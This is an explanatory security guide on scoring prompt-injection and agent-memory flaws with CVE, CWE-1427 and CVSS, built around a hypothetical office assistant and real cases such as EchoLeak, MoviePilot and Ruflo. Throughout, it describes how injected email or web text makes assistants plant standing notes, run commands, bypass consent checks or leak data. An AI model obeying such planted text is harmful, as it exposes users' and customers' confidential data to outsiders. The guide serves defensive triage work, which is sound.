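For the stranger's email, an analyst can score a finding such as "The office assistant saves instructions from outside mail as standing notes without asking the employee, so anyone who can email her can get it to send them the customer list. The assistant's developer can fix this."

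Data can cross a trust boundary in the diagram without crossing a security boundary. Outside mail does this every time the connector fetches it, and no rule forbids that. The stranger crosses a security boundary when his text becomes a standing instruction in the employee's memory, and again when he receives the customer list.

The CVE Program, which assigns catalogue numbers to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, uses a similar test. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Including implicit policies helps because few companies have a written policy that forbids strangers from adding to an assistant's memory.

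A CVSS score does not require a CVE number. The CVE program advises against numbering flaws in products that were never publicly available, so if the company built the office assistant for its own staff, the flaw would probably never get a number, but the team could still score it.

The team also needs evidence. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) says AI flaws are hard to classify, report and fix partly because they exploit probabilistic systems. One successful theft is enough to show the office assistant has a flaw, but the developer has to reproduce it, so the finding should include the wording of the email, the model version and the number of attempts and successes.

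An attack path with six conditions may contain fewer than six vulnerabilities. The CVE Program recommends separate CVE numbers for flaws that a supplier can fix independently, and a single number for conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination. A practical test is whether a weakness would still let someone break a rule if the developer fixed everything else. The database account passes this test, because an employee could still use it to read the records of customers outside her region. The mail connector's ability to write to any address does not, because employees routinely write to outsiders. Restricting the recipients is a good defence, but the lack of a restriction can't be given a CVSS score.

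### Three kinds of finding

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) sorts AI-related CVE records into non-AI flaws, supply-chain flaws and adversarial attacks on AI. For scoring, knowing whether and how an attacker crosses a security boundary is more useful than knowing which of these categories a flaw belongs to.

The easiest cases are conventional flaws in agent software. Suppose the assistant's memory runs on its own server, which accepts requests from any machine on the company network without a password. The team can score this with CVSS as it would any unprotected database, and only has to work out whose flaw it is. The CVE Program generally counts insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user made. The supplier therefore has a vulnerability to fix if the server came without a password check, but if the company's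 administrator switched the check off, the company has to switch it back on.

In other cases, an injection crosses a boundary through a tool. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists an older GitLab flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, an entry in a project's task list. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability catalogue, lists a worse flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source media manager whose assistant reads web pages and can run commands on the computer. An attacker could put instructions on a page that made the model run a command and mark it as already confirmed. VulnCheck, a security firm that issues CVE numbers, scored this flaw 8.7.

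Some flaws that involve a prompt are ordinary programming mistakes. Amazon's Strands Agents Tools required a person's consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could pass a "non-interactive" setting through another tool and bypass this requirement. Amazon fixed this in a new release. The team can score such a flaw without deciding whether it is an AI problem.

A user can talk a model into producing bad output without crossing any security boundary. Suppose an employee persuades the assistant to write an insulting poem about a customer, and nobody else sees it. She has gained no access and changed no data. The CVE Program advises against treating behaviour with no security impact as a vulnerability.

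Similarly, it does not treat getting past "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. An email getting past a prompt-injection filter is therefore not usually a vulnerability in itself. In EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the vulnerability was that an outsider could obtain confidential data.

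### How Microsoft draws the line

Microsoft stated in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) that the ability to inject a prompt "is not in itself a vulnerability". It becomes one if the injected text substantially changes the model's behaviour, for instance by making it perform a completely different task. Microsoft also excluded cases in which only the attacker sees the manipulated answer.

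Microsoft's current classification ties the severity of an injection more closely to the damage. It uses Microsoft's own severity levels, not CVSS scores.

| What the attacker achieves | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Takes another user's data or performs privileged actions for her through prompt injection, with no user interaction | Critical |
| Does the same, but needs one or more clicks from the user | Important |
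| Extracts other users' confidential inputs through the model | Important |
| Extracts the service's system prompt | Not a vulnerability |
| Obtains harmful or misleading content | In or out of scope, with no severity |

Microsoft's prompt-injection ratings would class the stranger's email as Critical or Important, depending on whether the employee's request for a summary counts as user interaction. Scoring the email with CVSS requires the same decision. Microsoft's ratings don't account for persistence, so a note that leaks the customer list every month would get the same rating as a single theft.

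In 2023 Microsoft listed system prompt extraction among its new vulnerability types, but it now excludes it. VulnCheck still counts it, and in November 2026 gave a score of 5.3 to a flaw in the monitoring product OpsTree REMS that let logged-in users read the system prompt, partly because the prompt could help an attacker write better injections. Microsoft's rule makes more sense for the office assistant, as long as its system prompt contains no secrets. If the developer has put a database password in the prompt, the team should score the exposed password.

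### Whether the flaw belongs to the model or the application

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares prompt attacks to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application, not the database. NVIDIA would assign a CVE to a flaw in a model only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and the CVE would help users find and repair that particular model. Its one possible exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training.

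NVIDIA publishes models, so it benefits from this rule, but the argument is sound for the office assistant. Every current model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, so the company would learn little from a CVE number for the model. The assistant's developer can block memory writes after the assistant reads outside mail, or check each tool call.

Whether an attack works can still depend on the model. In November 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Kiro Web, its online coding service, that let outsiders run commands in a customer's development environment when the agent used certain models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The CVE record names Kiro Web as the affected product. A team should likewise assign the finding to the product whose developer can stop the attack, and record which models it tested.

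### What the CVE Program has decided about AI

The CVE Program has no separate test for AI vulnerabilities. Its rules forbid numbering authorities, the organisations that assign CVE numbers, from basing a decision solely on the fact that a product uses AI. If an authority cannot decide after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem.

More specific guidance has been slow to come. At a January meeting of the CVE Board (2025), the program's AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey of its members about which cases should get a CVE number. By October, the group had shown the Board a draft playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads models. The group thought most problems arose in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's view.

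If a supplier refuses to assign a CVE number to a flaw, MITRE can still assign one after a valid dispute, as the assigner of last resort for part of the program. MITRE describes this as common when suppliers have a "bug bar" and assign numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk. Microsoft uses that term for its severity classification.

### CWE-1427

CWE classifies types of weakness, while a CVE number identifies one vulnerability in a particular product. Prompt injection is CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing that data from the developer's instructions. MITRE places it under command injection, a much older type.

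In early December 2026, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from a catalogue run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-1427. GCVE had listed 19 in mid-October. At least one of the 32 appears to be mislabelled. On 3 December, IBM applied CWE-1427 to a flaw in its IBM i operating system that involves an unsafe library call and no language model. IBM probably meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for their libraries in unsafe places.

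The total is also a poor count of prompt-injection flaws because the label does not cover all of them. According to the guidance for CWE-1427, another type may fit better if the developer wrongly trusted a third-party source, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The stranger's email could be such a case. But VulnCheck used CWE-1427 for MoviePilot, where the instructions also came from outside content, so the guidance allows either choice.

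Flaws with the same CWE label can have different CVSS scores. The MoviePilot and OpsTree flaws are both labelled CWE-1427, but one lets an outsider run commands on the computer and the other reveals some hidden instructions. For the office assistant, the team can use CWE-1427 to find similar cases but still has to describe the damage.

### Should harmful output get a score?

In *Beyond CVSS*, Barlow (2026) argues that harmful output should not be scored with CVSS. She writes for Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. If an injection makes a chatbot look up another customer's order, she would use CVSS, because the attacker has breached confidentiality. She would not use it if a model produces hateful language on request, because the harm is to the company's reputation and depends on who sees the text. For example, the same words would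 do far more damage in marketing for a children's book than on an internal page.

Barlow would instead rate such findings by type of harm, audience, exposure and the customer's own worst case. CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric, but as she points out, it covers physical injury caused by exploiting a technical flaw. Intigriti sells this kind of custom rating, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

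Many security teams organise their work around CVE numbers and CVSS scores, so they may not act on a finding that has neither. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security company Zafran, warns that AI-specific problems take longer to get from discovery to repair because they lack CVE-like identifiers. If researchers describe the same problem differently, companies find it harder to write detection rules and set repair deadlines.

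A flaw in Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, gives this worry some support. The flaw let attackers plant instructions that could steal passwords and delete files. It became public in March 2026, but VulnCheck did not publish its CVE record until August. A company that relied on CVE records would have missed it for five months.

But Context7 had a vulnerability that could be scored but had no record. Scoring the insulting poem would not get it fixed any sooner, because an honest analyst would have to choose None for all six impact metrics, and the resulting score of 0.0 would put the finding at the bottom of the queue. Claiming an integrity loss to raise the score would make the company's other scores less meaningful. The finding needs an identifier, an owner and a deadline, which the company can assign without CVSS.

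Barlow's approach also has a weakness, because she counts unsafe tool use and misleading responses as safety findings when either can result from an attack. For example, the assistant might tell an employee that a customer has cancelled a contract. If the model made up the claim, the team has a safety or quality problem. But if the claim came from a note that a stranger planted, the stranger has altered information the employee relies on, and the team can score the loss of integrity. A team that sorts findings by how the output looks could easily misclassify a real vulnerability as a safety finding.

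Numbering authorities don't always distinguish the two either. PointGuard AI's *Millie Chatbot Prompt Injection Vulnerability (CVE-2026-4399)* describes a chatbot that received a CVE number because users could bypass its restrictions with prompts. The restrictions existed only as instructions to the model. Such a case could qualify if the restrictions protected private data, but a number would add little if they only kept the chatbot polite.

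On balance, Barlow is right that harmful output should not get a CVSS score, and Zafran is right that it needs to be tracked. The company should track it on a separate list, with deadlines that someone enforces.

### A procedure for the office assistant

The team can put each finding through five steps:

1. Reproduce it. If nobody can, leave it in the threat model as a threat and plan a better test.
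2. Ask who gains access or control that the rules deny him. If nobody does, move the finding to the safety and quality list.
3. Name the product that contains the flaw and the party who can fix it.
4. Check that the flaw would still break a rule if the developer fixed everything else. If not, merge it with the finding it depends on.
5. Score it. If the product is publicly available, ask its supplier for a CVE number as well.

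Here is the result for three hypothetical findings:

| Step | Memory server needs no password | Stranger's email plants an instruction | Employee obtains an insulting poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce | Works every time | Works on some attempts | Works on most attempts |
| Boundary crossed | Anyone on the network can read and change her notes | A stranger controls a note and receives the customer list | None |
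| Who can fix it | The server's supplier, if this is the default | The assistant's developer | The assistant's developer, with better instructions or a filter |
| Separate flaw | Yes | Yes | Does not apply |
| Outcome | Score it | Score it | Put it on the safety list |

A small change can move a finding from one list to the other. If a stranger's email could make the assistant send the insulting poem to the customer from the employee's account, the stranger would be using the employee's access without permission, and the team should score that flaw.

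## Choosing CVSS values for a memory or tool flaw

An analyst scoring the stranger's email has to choose eleven values, four of which require difficult decisions: whether the employee took part in the attack, how to treat an attack that often fails, which systems count as separate, and how serious a planted note is. Together, these decisions can move the flaw from Medium to Critical. How much each one changes the score depends on the CVSS version, because 3.1 and 4.0 calculate scores differently.

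### The version 3.1 formula

Version 3.1 turns each metric value into a number and combines the numbers. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the formula, in which ISS is an intermediate figure for the combined damage:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                      if Scope is Unchanged
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15   if Scope is Changed

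Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = Impact + Exploitability                         if Scope is Unchanged
               = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)                if Scope is Changed
```

The calculator rounds the score up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. These are the constants:

| Metric | Constants |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
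| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.50 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

One analyst might decide that a stranger can exploit the office assistant's flaw over a network with Low attack complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. She might also set Scope to Changed and rate the loss of confidentiality High, integrity Low and availability None. ISS is then 1 − 0.44 × 0.78, or 0.657, which makes Impact 4.72. Exploitability is 3.89. The sum of Impact and Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08, is 9.29, which rounds up to a base score of 9.3.

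*Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a study by the US standards institute NIST, compared the formula's scores with the opinions of the people who maintain CVSS. The two differed by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. When two analysts' scores differ by a point or more, the cause is therefore probably the values they chose, not the formula. The study does not show whether the maintainers' opinions match the harm that flaws actually do.

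### The version 4.0 lookup

Version 4.0 has no such formula. Its metrics, including the threat and environmental ones, allow about 15 million vectors, which FIRST sorted into 270 sets of similar severity. Experts compared the sets, and FIRST used their answers to rank them with the Elo method, which is also used to rank chess players. Five members of a working group of more than 30 then marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and FIRST averaged their answers.

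To find a vector's set, the calculator assigns it a level in each of six groups, with 0 as the most severe:

| Group | Metrics | How the calculator assigns the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AV, PR, UI | 0 if Network, None and None; 1 if at least one of these holds and AV is not Physical; otherwise 2 |
| 2 | AC, AT | 0 if Low and None; otherwise 1 |
| 3 | VC, VI, VA | 0 if VC and VI are both High; 1 if any of the three is High; otherwise 2 |
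| 4 | SC, SI, SA | 0 if people could be injured; 1 if any of the three is High; otherwise 2 |
| 5 | Exploit Maturity | 0 if attacked or unknown; 1 if only a demonstration is public; 2 if nothing is reported |
| 6 | VC, VI, VA and how much the organisation needs each property | 0 if a High loss affects a property with a High requirement; otherwise 1 |

The six levels identify a score in a table. That score applies to the most severe vector with those levels, and the calculator subtracts a small amount from it for the others. *CVSS::v4*, an open-source implementation, shows the steps in code.

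Suppose the analyst gives the stranger's email the most severe value for all five exploitation metrics and records only two losses, a Low loss of integrity in the assistant (`VI:L`) and a High loss of confidentiality in a separate database (`SC:H`). The levels are 0, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 1, and the table gives 7.9. The most severe vector in the set has High for all three subsequent-system losses, while this one has High for one and None for two, so it is four steps below the top, out of a possible five. The next set down in group 4 scores 6.9, which is 1.0 lower, so the adjustment for this group is four-fifths of 1.0, or 0.8. The calculator averages this with zeros from the three other groups that have a lower set, then subtracts the average, 0.2, from 7.9 to get a final score of 7.7.

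If no loss in the vulnerable system is High, the lookup gives the same score whether the losses there are Low or None, so this vector would still score 7.7 with `VI:N`. A planted note that the analyst rates as a Low loss of integrity therefore adds nothing to the score.

The other effect concerns Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. FIRST separated them because defeating a security measure is much harder than repeating an attack until it wins a race condition, yet version 3.1 lowered the score equally for both. In version 4.0, `AC:H/AT:N` and `AC:L/AT:P` still produce the same score, so the distinction is visible only in the vector string. Having both doesn't lower the score further. In a worked example in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, adding `AT:P` to a vector that already has `AC:H` leaves the score at 7.7.

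### Attack Vector and Privileges Required

The stranger's email has an Attack Vector of Network because the assistant's own mail connector fetches it. FIRST would use Local if one system received the malicious data and passed it to a separate system containing the flaw, as when a browser saves a document that a word processor then opens. Local would also be the better choice if the employee asked the assistant to summarise a malicious file from a memory stick.

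Privileges Required is None because the stranger has no account. The attack uses the employee's access, but this metric covers only the privileges the attacker has before the attack. The value would be Low if a trainee used her own chat window to plant a note in a memory that her whole department shares.

### Does an ordinary question count as user interaction?

The email has no effect until the employee asks for a summary of her mail, and the customer list isn't moved until she asks for her monthly report. She doesn't know that either request helps an attacker.

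The User Interaction value is Required because the user must, even unknowingly, "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", which is FIRST's criterion in CVSS version 3.1.

Version 4.0 distinguishes two kinds of user interaction. Passive covers involuntary interaction in which the user does not bypass any protection, and FIRST's examples include visiting a website that an attacker has altered. Asking for a mail summary is very similar, so Passive fits. Active applies when the user must take specific, conscious steps with the attacker's material, such as accepting a security warning. If the assistant asked "Save this note?" before every memory write, the flaw would therefore be scored Active instead of Passive.

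User Interaction is None if the assistant summarises new mail and sends reports on a schedule, without anyone asking. The argument for also choosing None when a user has to prompt the assistant is that people normally use their assistants, so the attacker only has to wait. That is a reasonable point about risk, but it applies equally to visiting a website, which CVSS counts as user interaction.

### Does an attack that works one time in five have high complexity?

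Suppose one in five of the stranger's emails succeeds in planting its instruction. If the attempts are independent, ten emails give him an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, so the low success rate gives the company little protection.

In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity is High when success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, such as race conditions. The model's partly random choice of words is a similar condition, so High is defensible. Low requires "repeatable success", and an attack that works one time in five doesn't meet that requirement.

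In version 4.0, Attack Complexity concerns only security measures, and FIRST states that the metric does not relate to the number of attempts. A low success rate fits better under Attack Requirements, where the value Present covers attacks that an attacker may have to launch several times against one target. The stranger's email is therefore scored `AC:L/AT:P`. If the assistant had a prompt-injection filter and the stranger had to word his email to get past it, the score would be `AC:H/AT:P`.

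FIRST applies None when the attacker can expect the exploit to work in "all or most instances", but it gives no success rate at which Present becomes None. A team could reasonably treat anything above half as None and record the measured rate next to the vector. However, "instances" could also mean installations rather than attempts, and then an email that eventually works on every copy of the assistant would count as None. The comparison with race conditions is a better guide than this wording, because FIRST uses it specifically for attacks that need repeating.

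The rate may also depend on the model. FIRST allows several base scores for one flaw if the flaw behaves differently across product versions, provided the publisher gives the full set of values for each score. If the publisher gives only one score, it must be the highest. The developer could therefore publish one score for the assistant running on a model that follows the email's instructions one time in five, and a higher score for the assistant running on a model that follows them nine times in ten.

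Needing memory to be switched on does not count as an attack requirement, because FIRST tells analysts to assume the system has whatever configuration the attack needs. A company that has turned memory off can adjust its own score with environmental metrics.

### Is the mail system a separate system?

Under FIRST's rule for separating systems, the mail connector and the persistent memory are part of the vulnerable system because they serve only the assistant. The company's mail system and customer database also serve other people and programs, so they are subsequent systems. In CVSS version 3.1, Scope is Changed for the same reason.

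The mail system suffers little damage. It delivers a message from the employee's account that she did not intend to send, which might justify rating its integrity loss as Low. That rating would raise the recommended version 4.0 score, calculated below, by only 0.1.

The customer database is harder to score. In one of FIRST's examples, an application gives users restricted access to shared resources, and an attacker gets more access than intended. FIRST counts no impact on a subsequent system because a valid path across the trust boundary already exists. The office assistant also has a valid path to the database, so an analyst could cite this example to score the theft as `VC:H` instead of `SC:H`.

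That example closely matches the employee who uses the assistant to read records of customers outside her region, since she is a user with restricted access. The stranger is not a user and has no permitted access to exceed, so the general definition fits his email better. Other analysts could reasonably disagree, and some might record the loss in both places because the list also passes through the assistant's context window.

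When several assistants share a memory service, that service no longer serves only the office assistant, so poisoning it counts as damage to a subsequent system. With the other values recommended here, this lowers the score from 7.0 to 5.3, even though the planted note can affect more people.

### How serious is a planted note?

A single saved sentence can rate High for integrity, even though it is a small change. Under FIRST's definitions, High applies even if the attacker can change only a few files, provided the change has a direct, serious consequence for the system. Low is for changes that have no direct, serious impact and are either limited or have consequences the attacker doesn't control. The stranger chose the wording of a note that makes the assistant send out confidential data every month, so High fits better than Low. A planted note that only changed the assistant's preferred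 date format would be Low.

CVSS has no metric for repudiation, but FIRST counts it as an integrity loss when a user can deny a critical action because the system kept too few logs. If the company can't tell whether the employee or a stranger was responsible for a note, the analyst should say so when explaining the integrity rating.

Availability is None, because the assistant keeps working. An attacker who planted a different note could make it refuse all requests for reports, but FIRST tells analysts to rate an outcome they are confident the attacker can achieve with the flaw. If testing confirmed that attack, the analyst could reconsider the rating.

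### What these choices do to the score

The version 3.1 comparison starts with the vector that scored 9.3, which treats the planted note as a Low loss of integrity.

| Change to the vector | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | Critical |
| Scope from Changed to Unchanged | 8.2 | High |
| User Interaction from None to Required | 8.2 | High |
| Attack Complexity from Low to High | 7.5 | High |
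| All three | 5.9 | Medium |

All five rows describe the same email. By FIRST's definitions, Scope is Changed, User Interaction is Required and Attack Complexity is High, which gives 6.9. If the analyst also rates the planted note as a High loss of integrity, the score is 8.0.

Repeating the comparison in version 4.0 takes more rows because the analyst also has to decide where the losses belong:

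| How the analyst records the damage | `AT:N/UI:N` | `AT:N/UI:P` | `AT:P/UI:N` | `AT:P/UI:P` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List lost from a separate database, note Low (`VI:L`, `SC:H`) | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.9 | 4.9 |
| List lost from the assistant, note Low (`VC:H`, `VI:L`) | 8.8 | 7.1 | 8.3 | 6.0 |
| List lost from both, note Low (`VC:H`, `VI:L`, `SC:H`) | 9.2 | 8.3 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| List lost from a separate database, note High (`VI:H`, `SC:H`) | 9.2 | 8.3 | 8.9 | 7.0 |

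Version 4.0 scores range from 4.9 to 9.2, so they are no less sensitive to the analyst's choices than version 3.1 scores. Treating the database as separate raises the score from 8.2 to 9.3 in version 3.1 but lowers it from 8.8 to 7.7 in version 4.0. A team that switches versions should therefore expect the ranking of some of its findings to change.

The last row's final score, 7.0, uses the values recommended here. This table adds the memory server that needs no password and the employee who reads customers outside her region, assuming that her requests reliably work:

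| Finding | Losses (all others None) | Exploitation | Version 4.0 base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory server needs no password | `VC:H`, `VI:H` | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N` | 9.3 |
| Employee reads customers outside her region | `VC:H` | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:L/UI:N` | 7.1 |
| Stranger's email plants an instruction | `VI:H`, `SC:H` | `AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P` | 7.0 |

The flaw that lets an employee look at the wrong region's data has a base score 0.1 higher than the flaw that sends a stranger the whole customer list every month. Few companies would rank them in that order, and so small a difference is no reason to fix the higher-scoring flaw first.

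The team should explain each disputed value in a sentence and have a second person check the vector, because mistakes are easy to make. FIRST's own User Guide describes a flaw that leaks a password and affects only confidentiality, but the vector printed below it records only a loss of availability.

### Why EchoLeak has two scores

Microsoft and the NVD both used CVSS 3.1 to score EchoLeak, the attack in which an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. GCVE (2025) reproduces both vectors.

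| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector, Attack Complexity | Network, Low | Network, Low |
| Privileges Required, User Interaction | None, None | None, None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | High | High |
| Integrity | Low | None |
| Availability | None | None |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |

Scope and Integrity account for the whole 1.8-point gap. Changing only Scope in Microsoft's vector lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.2, and removing the integrity loss as well lowers it to 7.5. Scope contributes 1.1 points and Integrity 0.7, whichever is changed first.

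Microsoft has the better case on Scope. The mail and documents that Copilot reads also serve people and programs other than Copilot, so they fall outside its security scope. The right value for Integrity is less clear. The attacker made Copilot put an image in its answer, which is a small unauthorised change, but altered no stored data. The public description mentions only disclosure, which may be why the NVD chose None. An analyst who agreed with Microsoft on Scope and with the NVD on Integrity would give the flaw a score of 8.6.

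It is more surprising that Microsoft and the NVD agreed on the other metrics. Both recorded no user interaction, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question. With User Interaction set to Required, Microsoft's score would be 8.2 and the NVD's 6.5. Both also rated Attack Complexity as Low, although the attack got past an injection filter, a link filter and a list of approved sites. Low is defensible under version 3.1 if the same email would reliably work on any customer, but under version 4.0 getting past those defences would make the rating High.

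### What Ruflo's score of 10 leaves out

Ruflo is an open-source platform that runs groups of AI agents for the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. In its default installation, the bridge between agents and their tools accepted commands over the network without a password (CVE-2026-59726). According to MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), an attacker could use this flaw to run commands, read AI account keys and poison Ruflo's store of patterns learned from earlier work. The record gives every CVSS 3.1 base metric its most severe value, which produces a score of 10.

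This flaw was easy to score because the attacker needed no password or help from a user, did not rely on chance in the model's answers, and gained complete control.

Noma Security, which found the flaw, disclosed it on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within a day. But Callahan (2026), in *RufRoot*, points out that the patch does not remove entries an attacker has already planted. SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering* (2026) reports advice to replace the account keys, check the memory for tampering and rebuild the software containers from a clean image.

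The base score cannot reflect the need for this extra work. A flaw with the same vector in a program without memory would also score 10, the maximum. The record lists versions before 3.16.3 as affected, so a scanner that checks version numbers will report nothing once a company has updated, even if the agents are still following a planted pattern. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no known exploitation when the entry appeared in July, so this danger may not have affected anyone yet.

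CVSS version 4.0's supplemental metrics are a poor way to record the lasting damage from a memory or tool flaw, and they never affect the score.

Recovery has the values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable. FIRST defines it as how well a system restores its services, "in terms of performance and availability". An agent with poisoned memory may never have stopped working, so an analyst who reads the definition literally would choose Automatic, which wrongly suggests that nobody needs to act. User is more helpful because someone has to inspect the memory, but choosing it needs a written explanation.

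Vulnerability Response Effort has a similar weakness. It measures the effort of the quickest available response, which for Ruflo is a software update. FIRST rates a simple remote update as Moderate. This rating leaves out replacing keys and searching memory, which could take much longer.

Automatable records whether an attacker can reliably automate the attack against many targets, from finding them to exploiting the flaw. CISA answered yes to its own version of this question for both Ruflo and EchoLeak. The stranger's email would probably also get a yes, because he can send it to thousands of companies. The metric helps show how many assistants an attacker could reach, but not how long the damage lasts in each.

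Safety matters little for the office assistant, but it would matter if a planted note could change the dose that a hospital's assistant recommends. Unlike the other supplemental metrics, Safety has an environmental counterpart that does change the score. If the hospital's assistant had the same vector as the stranger's email, recording a risk of serious injury would raise its score from 7.0 to 8.6.

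FIRST also lets anyone add metrics, as long as they are in a separate group and leave the official ones unchanged. A company could add one for whether damage remains after patching. Other organisations would not recognise it, so customers would find a plain sentence in the advisory more useful, such as "After updating, search the memory for entries you did not create".

### Adjusting the score for current threats

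The threat group's only metric, Exploit Maturity, can lower a version 4.0 score considerably. With nothing entered, the calculator assumes that attackers are already using the flaw. FIRST notes that only 3 to 5 per cent of flaws with CVE numbers have known exploits, so most scores should fall once someone checks. For the stranger's email, the scores would be:

- 7.0 if attacks are known, or if no reliable information exists
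- 5.7 if a demonstration is public but nobody has reported an attack
- 3.8 if neither is known

A score of 3.8 would be misleading for the office assistant. Unreported means someone has checked reliable sources and found nothing. No outside service tracks attacks on an assistant that one company built for its own staff, so the team should leave the metric as Not Defined and keep 7.0. Even for a commercial product, a lack of public exploit code is less reassuring than usual, because the exploit may be a few sentences of ordinary English.

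Version 3.1 made smaller adjustments. Microsoft gave another Copilot flaw the same base values as EchoLeak, for a base score of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists a temporal score of 8.1 for it. The temporal score is the base score multiplied by 0.91 because exploit code was unproven and by 0.95 because an official fix existed, then rounded up to one decimal place.

These values also go out of date. When Microsoft last changed its part of the EchoLeak record, in February 2026, it still listed exploit code as unproven, although Aim Labs had demonstrated the attack.

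### Adjusting the score for one company

Environmental metrics let a company replace any base value with its own. FIRST gives an example in which a flaw's score falls from 9.3 to 2.0 after several changes, such as adding a firewall and restricting permissions, and the assumption that no exploit exists. FIRST recommends checking that each control works before changing a value, but it lets the company decide which control justifies which change. A team under pressure to shorten its list of critical flaws could therefore convince itself that a low score is justified.

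A company can often change Network to Adjacent for a system behind a firewall, but this doesn't suit an assistant that receives the stranger's email, which passes through the firewall as ordinary mail. The same change is reasonable for the memory server that needs no password if outsiders cannot reach it, and it lowers the score from 9.3 to 8.6.

The controls that the team identified while tracing the stranger's attack would have these effects, provided that they work:

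| Control in this company | Environmental change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 7.0 |
| Prompt-injection filter | Attack Complexity becomes High | 7.0 |
| Employee confirms each new note | User Interaction becomes Active | 6.9 |
| Customer data goes only to approved addresses | Loss in the database becomes Negligible | 6.0 |
| No memory writes after reading outside mail | Integrity loss in the assistant becomes None | 4.9 |
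| Both of the last two controls | No losses remain | 0.0 |

The filter has no effect on the score because the vector already has `AT:P`. Confirmation by the employee lowers the score by 0.1, which is enough to move the flaw from High to Medium. A company that must fix High flaws by a deadline should not delay the fix because of that change, since the employee might approve a convincing note.

The scores rank the two strongest controls in the wrong order for this company. Restricting recipients keeps the customer list from leaving by email, but the score is still 6.0 because the planted note remains. Blocking memory writes lowers the score to 4.9, although a stranger could still tell the assistant to send the list immediately. The order is wrong because the CVSS lookup gives more weight to a High loss in the assistant than to one in the customer database.

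The company can also state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. These requirements default to High, so setting them can lower the score but not raise it. They apply to the vulnerable system, so the company can't use them to reflect the value of the customer list if the analyst has scored its loss as an impact on a separate database.

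## How well CVSS scores separate attacks on language models

The office assistant's team scored the stranger's email 7.0 and the employee's reading of records from outside her region 7.1. If CVSS gives most attacks on language models such similar scores, it won't help much in deciding what to fix first. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) seems to be the first systematic test of this. They scored 56 published attacks and concluded that CVSS and three other systems separate them poorly. In their data, the CVSS scores differ more than that conclusion suggests, but they are also unreliable.

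### Fifty-six attacks and four scoring systems

Mansour Bahar and Wazan picked eight attacks from each of seven classes:

- white-box jailbreaks, which get a model to break its rules with the help of access to its internals
- black-box jailbreaks, which do the same using only ordinary queries
- prompt injection
- evasion, which makes a model misclassify text, for instance through small spelling changes
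- model extraction, which mostly recovers training data or other private text
- model inference, which reveals whether a particular text was in the training data
- poisoning, which plants harmful material in training data, the model or the documents it retrieves

They scored each attack with CVSS 3.1 and three other systems. DREAD, an older Microsoft method, averages five ratings, each out of ten, for factors such as damage and reproducibility. OWASP Risk Rating multiplies likelihood by impact and includes business harm such as lost reputation. SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization) uses a decision tree to recommend how urgently to act: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle or Immediate.

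Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity, chose the values. The researchers questioned answers that looked wrong, then averaged the three values for each factor. To see how much a CVSS or SSVC factor varied within a class, they calculated its entropy:

```
H = − Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)
```

Here pᵢ is the share of attacks with a given value. Entropy is 0 if every attack has the same value and 1 if the attacks split evenly between two values. For the numerical factors in DREAD and OWASP Risk Rating, the measure was the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

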